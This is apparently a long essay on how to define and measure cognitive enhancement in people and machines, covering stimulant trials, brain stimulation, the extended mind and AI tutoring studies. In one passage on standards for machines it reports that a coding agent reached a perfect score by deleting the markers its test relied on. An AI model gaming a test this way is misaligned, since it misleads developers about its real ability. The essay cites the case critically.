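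This definition works well as long as nobody assumes that more is better. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) use a similar definition in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, and they say that an enhancement, such as one that makes our sweat glands produce more sweat in the heat, may not be desirable.

Earp and colleagues collect cases in which less of a mental capacity seems better. Some people remember their own lives so thoroughly that it interferes with living. Grief counsellors who feel their clients' pain too strongly can become too exhausted to do their job. Some victims of domestic violence can't stop loving a partner who they know is dangerous. Concert performers take beta-blockers to weaken an ordinary stress reaction. This last case matters because the performers aren't ill, so one can't say the drug just returns them to normal.

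Earp and colleagues are interested in cases where an intervention reduces the capacity it targets. These cases differ from interventions that suppress one process in order to strengthen another. For instance, when the target is recall, magnetic pulses to the brain can improve it by disrupting the short-term store for speech sounds, which reduces confusion between similar words.

A defender of the augmentative view could correctly point out that something always increases. The pianist has less stress but more composure, and the counsellor has less empathy but more control over it. But if we can redescribe any decrease as an increase in something else, we can no longer use "more" to tell whether a change was an enhancement, and we have to decide which description matters.

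### A better chance of a good life

Earp and colleagues prefer the welfarist definition, which Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed earlier. It defines an enhancement as any change in a person's biology or psychology that increases their chances of leading a good life in their circumstances. The change can either increase or reduce a capacity. A beta-blocker can be an enhancement for a nervous pianist but not for someone running away from a bear. The definition also covers new abilities, such as sensing magnetic fields, which some people can do with implanted magnets.

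This is probably the best of the four as a guide to whether a person should want an intervention, but it is less good at identifying a *cognitive* improvement. A pill that made an unhappy mathematician content by removing both her talent for mathematics and her interest in it might improve her life, but it wouldn't improve her thinking. Conversely, a person might become a much better mathematician but a lonelier one.

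Hirsch argues that the welfarist account fails as a definition, mainly because its supporters never say what well-being is. Some philosophers identify it with pleasure, others with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods such as health and friendship. If well-being depends on a person's own attitudes, nobody can call an intervention an enhancement without first asking the person who will receive it. Hirsch also objects that the definition builds in a value judgement that many people in the debate reject. For example, someone might want to become more generous at the expense of their own well-being. Because the definition also treats medicine as a kind of enhancement, a doctor might have to tell a patient that an operation will count as a treatment only if it contributes to the patient's well-being.

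The complaint about well-being is less damaging in everyday cases, because the three rival theories often lead to the same conclusion. Relief from a traumatic memory, for example, gives pleasure, satisfies a desire and restores health. Different conclusions are more likely for superhuman minds. If someone gave up all friendship in return for an understanding of physics that no human has ever had, the theories could easily lead to three different conclusions about that person's well-being.

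Hirsch would keep well-being as a reason for or against offering an intervention, and makes that reason more precise with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Dan Brock. Primary functions, such as walking and communicating, are valuable in almost any life, while agent-specific functions are valuable only for particular plans. A musician might gain more from a device that gave her absolute pitch than from an operation to cure a slight limp, but most people would not. The further an ability exceeds the human range, the more likely it is to be agent-specific, so a builder needs a stronger justification for promising that it will benefit everyone.

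Nagel (2014), in *Enhancement for well-being is still ethically challenging*, points out that parents who give a healthy child stimulants usually want the child to flourish, but may still do harm. A welfarist can accept this, because under the welfarist definition the drug is an enhancement only if it actually raises the child's chances of a good life. But this means that nobody can know at the first dose whether the drug is an enhancement.

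### Success that comes from ability

In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard look for a standard for improvement within thinking itself. They use a series of imaginary cases to argue that cognitive enhancement should help people achieve more, whereas many writers assume it should give people more knowledge.

In the first case, surgeons secretly fit a man called Chip with an implant that always gives him a correct belief about which way he is facing. He has more true beliefs than before but doesn't know where they come from. He would be better off still if he did, so the number of true beliefs can't be the only standard for improvement.

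In the second, genetic enhancement makes a detective called Lestrade better at seeing how facts explain each other, and he works out which of three suspects committed a murder. A colleague who takes Lestrade's word for it also knows who did it, but only Lestrade understands why it must be that suspect. Carter and Pritchard argue that a person can even have this understanding without knowledge. Suppose a man asks a fire officer why his house burned down, and she correctly blames the wiring. Everyone else nearby in a fire officer's uniform is on the way to a fancy-dress party and would have misled him. Many philosophers would say he doesn't know the cause, because he could easily have asked the wrong person, but he still seems to understand why it happened.

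According to Carter and Pritchard, these successes all come mainly from the person's own ability. An archer achieves something by hitting the target through skill, but not if a dog carries the arrow to the bullseye. Cognitive enhancement should therefore raise the level of people's cognitive achievements.

This explains well why we don't think a stolen answer sheet improves a student's mind. It is less convincing when the answer matters more than who deserves the credit. A hiker lost in fog would be glad to have Chip's implant. If a device showed a doctor the correct diagnosis for every patient, the doctor might achieve less than before even though the patients did much better. Carter and Pritchard could reply that a device can become part of its user if the two are integrated closely enough, so that its successes are the doctor's too. Whether the device improves the doctor's mind would then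 depend on whether it counts as part of that mind.

Critics such as Leon Kass and Michael Sandel raise the opposite worry, that enhancement would make success too easy to be worth much. Winning a video game with a cheat code is hardly an achievement. Carter and Pritchard answer with the example of Moddy, who takes the wakefulness drug modafinil, concentrates for longer and solves a mathematical problem she would otherwise have abandoned. She still did the mathematics herself, so most of the credit is hers. People who find their usual problems easier may also move on to harder ones.

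### Standards for a machine

Engineers can repair a corrupted file, but a machine belongs to no species whose normal functioning could show them where repair stops and enhancement starts. The welfarist definition also fails if the machine has no welfare, because no change could then make its life go better. Whether any machine could have welfare is an open question. Builders could sensibly ask instead whether a change benefits the people the machine affects, but the answer depends on those people as much as on the machine. The same increase in a chatbot's persuasiveness might be better for honest users and worse for everyone else.

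The augmentative standard is the easiest to apply to machines, because it needs only a measure. But it would also count as an improvement the perfect score that Zhang and colleagues' coding agent got by deleting the markers its test relied on. The achievement standard works better here. We can ask whether a machine's success came from the ability the test was meant to measure, as we can with the archer and the dog, without deciding whether the machine feels anything. Carter and Pritchard usually describe success as true belief, but someone who denies that machines have beliefs could use correct answers instead.

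For a machine without welfare, then, builders could require that a change increase a named capacity, with evidence that the machine's results come from that capacity. They would have to judge separately whether the result is good for people. If a machine did have welfare, they would also have to consider whether a new capacity made it worse off, as being unable to forget does for some people.

### Harder work and worse choices

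Carter and Pritchard stipulate that modafinil helps Moddy. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested modafinil and two other drugs on problems that reward careful thought. In each problem, participants chose from 10 or 12 items of different weights and values to pack the most valuable load they could into a knapsack with a weight limit.

The obvious method, adding whichever remaining item has the highest value for its weight, can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are a 6 kg one worth £30 and two 5 kg ones worth £24 each. The 6 kg item goes in first because it is worth the most per kilogram. Neither of the others then fits, so the load is worth £30, whereas the two 5 kg items together are worth £48.

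Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took a capsule of methylphenidate (30 mg), dextroamphetamine (15 mg), modafinil (200 mg) or a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. Ninety minutes later they began the tests, which included eight knapsack problems. They had two attempts at each problem, of up to four minutes each.

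People found the best load about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. But the average value of their loads was slightly lower on the drugs, and they put in more effort. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack. On dextroamphetamine they spent about 19 seconds longer and made about seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been chance. With all three drugs, each move added less value on average, a drop equal to the effect of making the problem 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. Their first full load also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

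The averages don't show that people whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on each drug, and the other way round. The study had only 40 volunteers and one session per drug, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The volunteers also took standard tests of reaction time, planning, spatial working memory and the ability to stop an action, but neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect a person's packing. A developer who had tested the drugs only on these separate functions would therefore have had little idea who would get worse at the more complicated packing task.

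If the drugs were meant to increase the capacity for effort, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine worked. Judged by cognitive achievement, all three drugs did slight harm or had no effect. A welfarist would want to know more about the user, because someone with a dull job might gladly give up a little quality in their work for the will to finish it.

The drugs do somewhat better on simpler tests. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), Roberts, Jones and colleagues combined 47 studies of people who had slept normally. They measured effects in standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. The overall effect was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, and they found none for dextroamphetamine. An effect of 0.21 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Methylphenidate had larger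 effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

*Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) covers 48 studies with 1,409 participants and also finds small but significant gains from stimulants. It analyzes methylphenidate and amphetamine together, so much of the effect may come from methylphenidate. *Enhancement stimulants* reports a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and other abilities, though the trial was designed to detect only medium or larger effects. Roberts and colleagues add that users believe in these drugs more than the evidence warrants, possibly because people notice how hard they are working more easily than how well they are working.

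### Why we are not cleverer already

If a small chemical change could improve thinking without drawbacks, natural selection might have made it long ago. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg made this idea a test for proposed enhancements. The 2021 version calls it the "evolutionary optimality challenge": anyone who proposes a beneficial enhancement should explain why we haven't already evolved to be that way. The idea is also called Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last.

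Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds of answer. One is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was hard to supply when food was scarce. Wide heads were also dangerous at birth before surgeons could perform caesareans. A treatment that gave the brain more energy, or made it grow a little more before birth, might therefore have harmed our ancestors and still be good for us.

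Another answer is that evolution could not have made the change. Mutations could not have produced a silicon chip, so the absence of chips from our brains is not evidence that chips would harm us.

Third, evolution's standard differs from ours. Constant worry may have helped our ancestors survive and raise children, but we can reasonably prefer to worry less. Bostrom and colleagues compare the designer of such a change to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a device for collecting rain.

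Modafinil is harder to justify. Sleep seems to do more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about drugs that reduce it. The risk of TsviBT's plan to combine many genetic variants associated with high IQ also depends on why people lack those variants. If people lack some of them only because harmful mutations keep arising faster than selection can remove them, the plan might do little harm, but if the variants raise IQ while impairing something else, combining enough of them to gain seven standard deviations could do a great deal.

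One reason to expect drawbacks is that people do many tasks best with a moderate amount of a capacity. Suppose a writer is listing ideas on a series of topics. Each topic has eight ideas to find, the writer finds half of the remaining ideas each minute, and changing topic takes two minutes. A writer who spends one minute on each topic finds 80 ideas an hour. Spending two minutes gives 90, three gives 84, and six gives 59. A drug that made people persist for one more minute would help a writer who usually leaves after one minute but hinder one who usually leaves after two.

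That could explain why stimulants often help people with low baseline scores but do little for those with high ones. In 2005 Delia Randall, John Shneerson and Sandra File found that modafinil improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. It could also explain the reversal that Bowman and colleagues found, if the better packers were already persisting for about the right time.

Improving one ability can also weaken another. Suppose two equally important abilities share 50 units of a resource, and the score on each is the square root of what it receives. An even split gives each a score of 5. If an intervention moves 24 units from the second to the first, the first rises to 7 and the second falls to 1. The loss is twice the gain because each extra unit adds less than the one before. If evolution has already produced the best split, any large shift will cause a greater loss than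 gain.

Some real cases look like such a trade. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a man, Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who found faces hard to remember because their expressions kept changing. Andrew Conway, Nelson Cowan and Michael Bunting found in 2001 that people with high working-memory capacity were less likely to notice their own name in a message they were supposed to ignore. This helps when they need to concentrate but is a drawback if the message is a warning. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* reports similar trade-offs with electrical brain stimulation.

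None of this proves that every gain causes a loss elsewhere. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which would be strange if abilities always competed. The square-root example also assumes a fixed supply, and modern people can eat more. Engineers can give a machine more hardware, and evolution hasn't tuned its abilities against each other in an ancestral environment. But machines can still have trade-offs, since a neural network that learns a new task may get worse at an old one. A builder should therefore test other abilities as well as the one an intervention was meant to change.

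### Adding up gains and losses

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a better capacity for abstract symbols might be worth having even if it left less of the brain for smell or detecting movement. A mathematician might accept that trade, but a bus driver, who needs to detect movement, probably shouldn't. When a change improves some abilities and weakens others, judging it overall requires combining the scores, and the method of combining them can determine whether the change counts as an improvement.

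Suppose a treatment takes a person who was at the 50th percentile for recall, reasoning and attention to the 95th, 80th and 35th percentiles.

| Way of combining the three scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of the percentiles | 50 | 70 |
| Mean in standard deviations, turned back into a percentile | 50 | 76 |
| Geometric mean of the percentiles | 50 | 64 |
| Harmonic mean of the percentiles | 50 | 58 |
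| Lowest percentile | 50 | 35 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. The harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A low score lowers both of these more than it lowers the ordinary mean. The second row differs from the first because percentiles are unevenly spaced. Going from the 80th to the 95th percentile takes a bigger rise in ability than going from the 50th to the 65th.

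The treatment counts as an improvement under four of the five methods, but that majority doesn't settle the question. An air traffic controller whose attention had dropped to the 35th percentile might have to find another job, no matter how good their recall had become. Neither profile is better on every ability, so even with the ordinary mean, the result depends on the weights. If recall and reasoning are weighted equally, the treatment makes the person worse overall once attention gets more than about 71% of the total weight.

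The same choice affects published scores for AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave equal weight to ten abilities and added up the results. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system make up for having no long-term memory by being excellent at mathematics. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. The formula gives the ordinary mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives about 64 for the person in the example.

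The AI systems lose much more. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%, although the systems themselves haven't changed. (The ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5 add up to 57%.) A developer using Fourati's measure would also have different priorities. Raising GPT-5's score for storing long-term memories from zero to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary mean but raise the geometric mean from 16% to roughly 55%.

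A single zero should make a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive value, and the result depends heavily on that value. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%. Yet few people would say that a system with 1% of a normal ability to store memories was much more intelligent than a system with none.

Fourati's main argument for the stricter average is that abilities depend on each other, so the weakest one limits the rest. This is sometimes true. A person who can't remember the start of a long argument will struggle to follow it. But GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite a zero for storing memories, so that weakness evidently did not limit everything. Fourati also points out that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard set of reasoning puzzles, where two versions scored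 about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since an easier set of puzzles would have matched a higher average.

The choice can even reverse a ranking. Fourati applies the method to 17 benchmarks that Google used to compare leading models in late 2025. On the ordinary mean of those scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5. On the geometric mean, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wins by 42.3 to 39.7. The main reason is one test of understanding what is on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. A user should give that test a lot of weight when choosing an assistant to operate a computer, but could ignore it when choosing one to help with chemistry.

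Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing an ordinary average alongside the stricter one. Builders could go further by publishing every score and announcing, before they start, how far they will let each ability fall. Setting those limits would still require judgement, but the air traffic controller could see the limit for attention and refuse the treatment.

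## Where an intervention acts

An air traffic controller who relies on software to flag converging aircraft could take an attention test with the software on or off. The two scores might lead to opposite conclusions about the same treatment. Before comparing scores, people need to agree on where they expect the improvement to be. "Where" can mean four things.

Suppose a company sells a headset that passes a weak current through the brain to improve arithmetic. We can describe where the headset acts in four ways. The physical site is the part of the brain that the current reaches. The place in the structure of abilities is the ability that improves, which could be arithmetic alone or a general ability that arithmetic draws on. The system boundary determines whether we test the customer alone or the customer wearing the headset. The stage is when the headset helps, which could be while the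 customer learns a method or uses it. The company could know any one of these without knowing the other three.

### Two sites for learning numbers

In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement*, Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) had healthy adults learn a new set of number symbols over six days while a weak current passed through one of two brain areas. According to Gizmodo's *Boosting brain power comes at a price*, the 19 volunteers learned by trial and error what each symbol meant, such as a cylinder for five. One of the stimulated areas was the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, which is active when people judge quantities. The other was the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which people use for planning and holding information in mind.

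The researchers measured how well the volunteers learned the symbols and how automatically they then processed them. In a common test of automaticity, people see a small 8 beside a large 3 and say which is physically larger. Fluent readers of numbers hesitate because they can't help noticing that 8 is the greater number. Stimulating the parietal area improved learning but made processing of the new symbols less automatic. Stimulating the prefrontal area impaired learning but made processing more automatic.

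Cohen Kadosh told MIT Technology Review (2013) that we can't ask for everything without giving something up. That is a lot to conclude from 19 people, some of whom received only sham stimulation, and the loss of automaticity might have disappeared with more practice. But the opposite results at the two sites rule out the simple explanation that the current just made people more alert, since alertness should have helped in much the same way at both. A company that tested only learning would therefore put its electrodes at a different site from one that tested only automaticity, and both could say they had improved people's handling of numbers.

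Naming the right brain area does not specify an intervention precisely enough. Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues (2010), in *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*, found that the direction of the current between the two parietal lobes determined whether number learning got better or worse. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2014) tried both directions on two people with dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with numbers, and got the opposite pattern. With only two people, this could be chance, but it is a good reason to test each new group of users. The task matters too. *Anodal High-definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* reports that stimulating the left parietal cortex helped with mental arithmetic and stimulating the right did not.

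The best site to stimulate may also change as a person learns. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition* (Lazzaro, Fucà and colleagues, 2022) explains that young children use both prefrontal and parietal areas to process numbers, and rely more on the left parietal cortex as they become fluent. In this review, 20 of 26 reports found that stimulation improved number skills. That count doesn't show how large the gains were, and researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked.

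### General ability or particular skills

Schooling raises IQ scores. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway used the staggered timing to compare more than 100,000 men, and estimated that each extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points. But an IQ score combines vocabulary, reasoning, memory and other skills, so it can rise because pupils have become more intelligent in general or because they have improved at several separate skills.

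Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to find out which. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at school in Scotland at about age 11. At about 70, they took ten tests of reasoning, memory, speed and other abilities. The researchers adjusted for the childhood scores because cleverer children tend to stay at school longer.

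Researchers could distinguish a general gain from a set of particular ones by checking whether scores rise in proportion to each test's loading on the general factor, *g*, which measures how heavily the test depends on it. If schooling raises *g* by 0.15 of a standard deviation, scores should rise by 0.12 on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.06 on a test with a loading of 0.4. If the gains don't follow this pattern, schooling is probably acting on something other than *g*.

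Ritchie and Bates's team compared three statistical models of how schooling affects scores on the ten tests. In the first, schooling affected scores only by raising *g*. In the second, it raised *g* and also had extra effects on particular tests. In the third, which fitted best, it affected scores on particular tests but not *g*. Schooling was linked to scores on seven of the tests, most strongly the one for remembering stories. The three tests with no link were repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, and remembering a sequence of positions, all of which psychologists use to measure working memory.

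The evidence for the favoured model is good but not overwhelming. On an index that penalises a model for each additional link, it scored about ten points better than the next-best model, which statisticians usually treat as a clear difference. On a common measure of absolute fit, all three models scored almost the same. The researchers had only one test from childhood, taken nearly 60 years earlier, so schooling could have produced a general gain that had since faded. They also point out that *g* is not exactly the same quantity in the three models, because it is whatever the tests still have in common after the model has accounted for schooling.

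Specific gains can still be broad. In the winning model, people with more schooling did better at solving visual puzzles, pairing words, matching symbols quickly and remembering stories. Most people would call somebody who improved at all of these cleverer, whether or not the gains matched the loadings on *g*. The result matters more to somebody who wants the gains to extend to tasks that no school teaches, because a rise in *g* would be a reason to expect that and separate gains would not.

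Working-memory training is a more direct test, because its developers chose a function that they thought much of reasoning depends on. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 87 studies in a meta-analysis and found almost no gain in reasoning from practising memory tasks. All the studies tested people before and after training and had a control group, and together they provided 145 comparisons. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains elsewhere, as they should have if training had strengthened something that reasoning depends on.

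Working memory training may have failed to improve reasoning because the programmes were too short. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* mentions programmes that lasted only 10 or 12 hours in total, and finds it unsurprising that they failed to change something as broad and stable as reasoning ability. A school year, by comparison, is hundreds of hours. But the shortness of these programmes isn't a reason to buy one. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which combines six earlier meta-analyses, found only a small improvement even in working memory itself, which the training targets.

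### Otto's notebook

The boundary of a system is harder to find by experiment, because people disagree about what would count as finding it. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known argument for drawing it widely. In their example, Inga remembers where a museum is, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. According to their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call the same process thinking inside the head. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that it holds some of his beliefs.

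On Clark's account, a tool counts as part of the mind only if it meets certain conditions, which Gligorov (2023) lists in *Not Extended, but Enhanced*. The person must have the tool reliably to hand and usually consult it, find the information easily, accept it more or less automatically, and have consciously endorsed it at some point. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a reference book in a distant library doesn't. Gligorov adds that the extended-mind argument doesn't help defend drugs, gene editing or brain stimulation, because these change the organism itself rather than extending it.

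Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that Clark and Chalmers had confused coupling with constitution. Someone doing long multiplication writes down a number and reads it back for the next step. The paper and the person's thinking are coupled because each affects the other, but it doesn't follow that the paper is part of the thinking. *Extending the Transhuman Person* (Tanton, 2025) cites a similar comparison by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. People have small teeth and short guts because they eat soft, cooked food, but nobody thinks a soup pot is part of the digestive system.

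Clark answered that the argument rests on what the notebook does as well as on its connection to Otto. He could point to experiments on how people use outside help, such as one Tanton describes in which volunteers programmed a simulated video recorder. Depending on the version of the task, the programme details were in plain view, behind a mouse click or in the volunteers' own memories, and people relied on whichever source was quickest. This is good evidence that people don't much care whether information is inside their heads, but weaker evidence about what a mind consists of, because using a tool when it is convenient does not make it part of the user.

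The parity principle also depends on how much detail we use to describe the job. If the job is getting to the museum, the notebook and Inga's memory do it equally well. But thinking of the museum may also remind Inga of a painting, a friend she went with and a better café next door, while Otto's notebook can remind him only of what he wrote down. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about Otto and still disagree about whether his notebook performs the same function as memory.

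Tanton avoids the dispute by adopting Sterelny's more modest view, on which tools are scaffolding that supports thinking without necessarily being part of it. On this view, an external tool can still be an enhancement. The US Navy developed a flight suit that uses puffs of air to signal when a helicopter is tilting and can turn the wearer's movements into commands, so that someone with little experience can hold a helicopter in a hover. In *The Matrix*, a character learns to fly one by having the skill loaded into her brain. Tanton argues that if both methods give a person the same capacity, they have an equal claim to be enhancements.

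That seems right as long as the wearer keeps the suit on. The two pilots would do equally well in a test with the suit, but only one could fly home if it broke. This difference matters to a buyer whether or not the suit counts as part of the pilot.

### What a calculator does for its user

Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, distinguish enhancement from the broader category of "intellectual augmentation". They define an enhancement as something that improves a person's functioning beyond the normal range or gives the person a capacity that people don't normally have. Intellectual augmentation includes anything that improves people's decisions or mental performance, so every cognitive enhancement is also an augmentation. A calculator may be an augmentation without being an enhancement, because it helps someone reach the right answer to a hard multiplication by doing the multiplication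 for them, without making them any better at mathematics.

The distinction depends on whether the person's own functioning changes, not on how directly the device works. A headset that stimulated the brain to improve concentration and one that beeped when its user's mind wandered would both augment attention.

They are mainly interested in AI advisers. They imagine a man called Theodore, who has retirement savings to invest and doesn't want to learn how. He would do nothing wrong by leaving the decisions to a good adviser, human or artificial, even though he would never develop his own skill at investing. They worry more about a person who makes every serious moral decision on a machine's advice and can only repeat the machine's reasons, because that person has failed to develop an important part of themselves. An adviser that asked questions, as Socrates did, would leave the reasoning to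 the user.

Someone who accepts the extended mind theory could say that when Theodore's adviser reasons, Theodore reasons too. Erler and Müller think this answer is only as strong as the controversial theory behind it. But a buyer may not need to settle the theory. Theodore can find out how well he invests with and without the adviser, and neither result depends on whether philosophers count the adviser's reasoning as his.

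Nyholm, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, has a more extreme example. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo had no arms, so a man who worked for its developer, DeepMind, sat opposite Lee and placed the stones where it told him to. Nyholm asks whether this man had become better at Go than Lee. (The real man, Aja Huang, was a strong amateur who had helped to write the program, so for the sake of argument Nyholm imagines someone who hardly knew the rules.)

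If AlphaGo was part of the man's mind, his mind could beat Lee's. But Karina Vold and Chalmers, who are sympathetic to the idea of the extended mind, think that the more independently an AI system works, the less plausible it is to count it as part of its user. On that view, the man's mind was no better than before, and he merely behaved as if it were. Nyholm suggests we might call him "artificially intelligent". Likewise, a company that used AI could have a better collective mind or merely act as if it did. Nyholm also suggests asking who deserves praise. The man who placed the stones showed no special effort or talent, which counts against saying that AlphaGo enhanced him.

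As AI systems improve, they require less input from their users, which makes them worse candidates for being part of their users' minds. This is awkward for people who hope to keep up with AI by using it. An AI agent that completes a day's programming without help may be extremely useful to the person who requested it, but it is more like a colleague than like Otto's notebook.

A second difficulty is that, under Clark's conditions, a tool becomes part of the mind partly because its user accepts what it provides without much scrutiny. That is reasonable for Otto, who wrote the notebook himself. Accepting a chatbot's output this way is close to what Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, call "cognitive surrender", handing judgement over to a machine without reflection. They want people to treat AI as part of the self while remaining responsible for setting goals and evaluating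 the results. Checking an AI system carefully would make it safer but, by Clark's standard, less a part of the user's mind.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan defines a biomedical enhancement as an intervention that acts directly on the body or brain. Meacham (2015), in *The Subject of Enhancement*, objects that a capacity exists in the relation between an organism and its surroundings, which is a reason to look beyond the person and the tool. Learning to read gave people great advantages where others could read, but it would be no enhancement in a society that had no use for writing. Similarly, we shouldn't assume that an ability measured in a laboratory will be worth as much elsewhere. But the brain may still be the right place to intervene, because someone who can read keeps the skill while living in a society without writing and can use it again on leaving.

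### Testing a model or a whole system

AI developers face the same choice when they test their products. A language model usually reaches its users with instructions, search, a place to run code, and other software, together called a harness. In the DeepMind proposal for measuring machines against ten human faculties, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to isolate the model, and the parts may not be separable anyway. Testing the model alone also wouldn't show users how the product will perform. The human brain has specialised parts too, and people are tested with those parts in place.

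They admit that, under this approach, testers will credit the same model with more intelligence if it scores higher with better software around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tests also stop measuring what they should. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They advise testers to at least give human volunteers the same tools as the machine.

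The advice makes the comparison fair, but it can change what the test measures. If a person and a machine can both use a search engine, both may get full marks on a history test, and the testers will learn nothing about either one's memory. That hardly matters when the purpose is to choose a research assistant, but a test of whether machines have overcome their weakness at storing long-term memories has to exclude the tools.

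Whether an intervention counts as progress can also depend on which of the two boundaries is used. Zhang and colleagues' self-rewriting agents got much better at real software problems while the language model inside them stayed the same. Developers can avoid most of the confusion by reporting results for both the model and the whole system when they can separate the two, and by naming the software in any claim when they can't.

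### Learning with help and working with help

Whether help with a task also helps a person learn depends on when they get it. Lazzaro and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of electrical stimulation that separated experiments in which people were stimulated while learning from those in which they were stimulated during the final test. Stimulation improved learning more than it improved performance. A student might therefore benefit more from wearing a stimulation headset while studying than during an exam.

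AI tutors can have the opposite effect. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed some mathematics, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without computers or notes. One group practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used the same model, instructed to give hints and not answers. The rest practised with only their books and notes.

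| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with never having had it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. They didn't realise they had learned less, so their opinion of the chatbot would have been a poor guide to its value. There was a gain of 48% in the practice sessions but a loss in the exam, so a company and a critic could truthfully report opposite results.

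The experiment took place at one school, and the exam came straight after the practice, so we can't infer from it what several years with a chatbot would do. It also doesn't show exactly why the tutor was less harmful. The tutor withheld answers, but its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem, whereas the ordinary chatbot had to work out the solutions and got only about half of them right. The pupils may have been harmed partly by thinking too little and partly by copying mistakes. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but they would supply the answer just as readily.

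A smaller experiment suggests that adults can have the same problem even when the help is good. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without the assistant. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

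The programmers with AI who did well in the quiz tended to ask the assistant for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. This fits the result for the tutor that gave hints. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. A better test would assign some programmers to ask only for explanations and others to ask only for code.

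Neither experiment shows that people should learn without AI. A programmer who will always have an assistant might sensibly care more about what they can do with it than what they can do alone. But checking the assistant's work requires finding errors in code, so losing that skill could make the programmer worse both alone and with the assistant.

Interventions on machines can also act at different stages. Burnell and colleagues note that many current AI systems learn only during training or from what they read within a single task. If an engineer pastes the manual for new software into a model's instructions, the model may use the software well for the rest of that conversation but lack the information in the next one. Further training on the manual could make the gain last. Both versions of the model would get the same score on a test that included the manual in their instructions.

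### When the location has to come first

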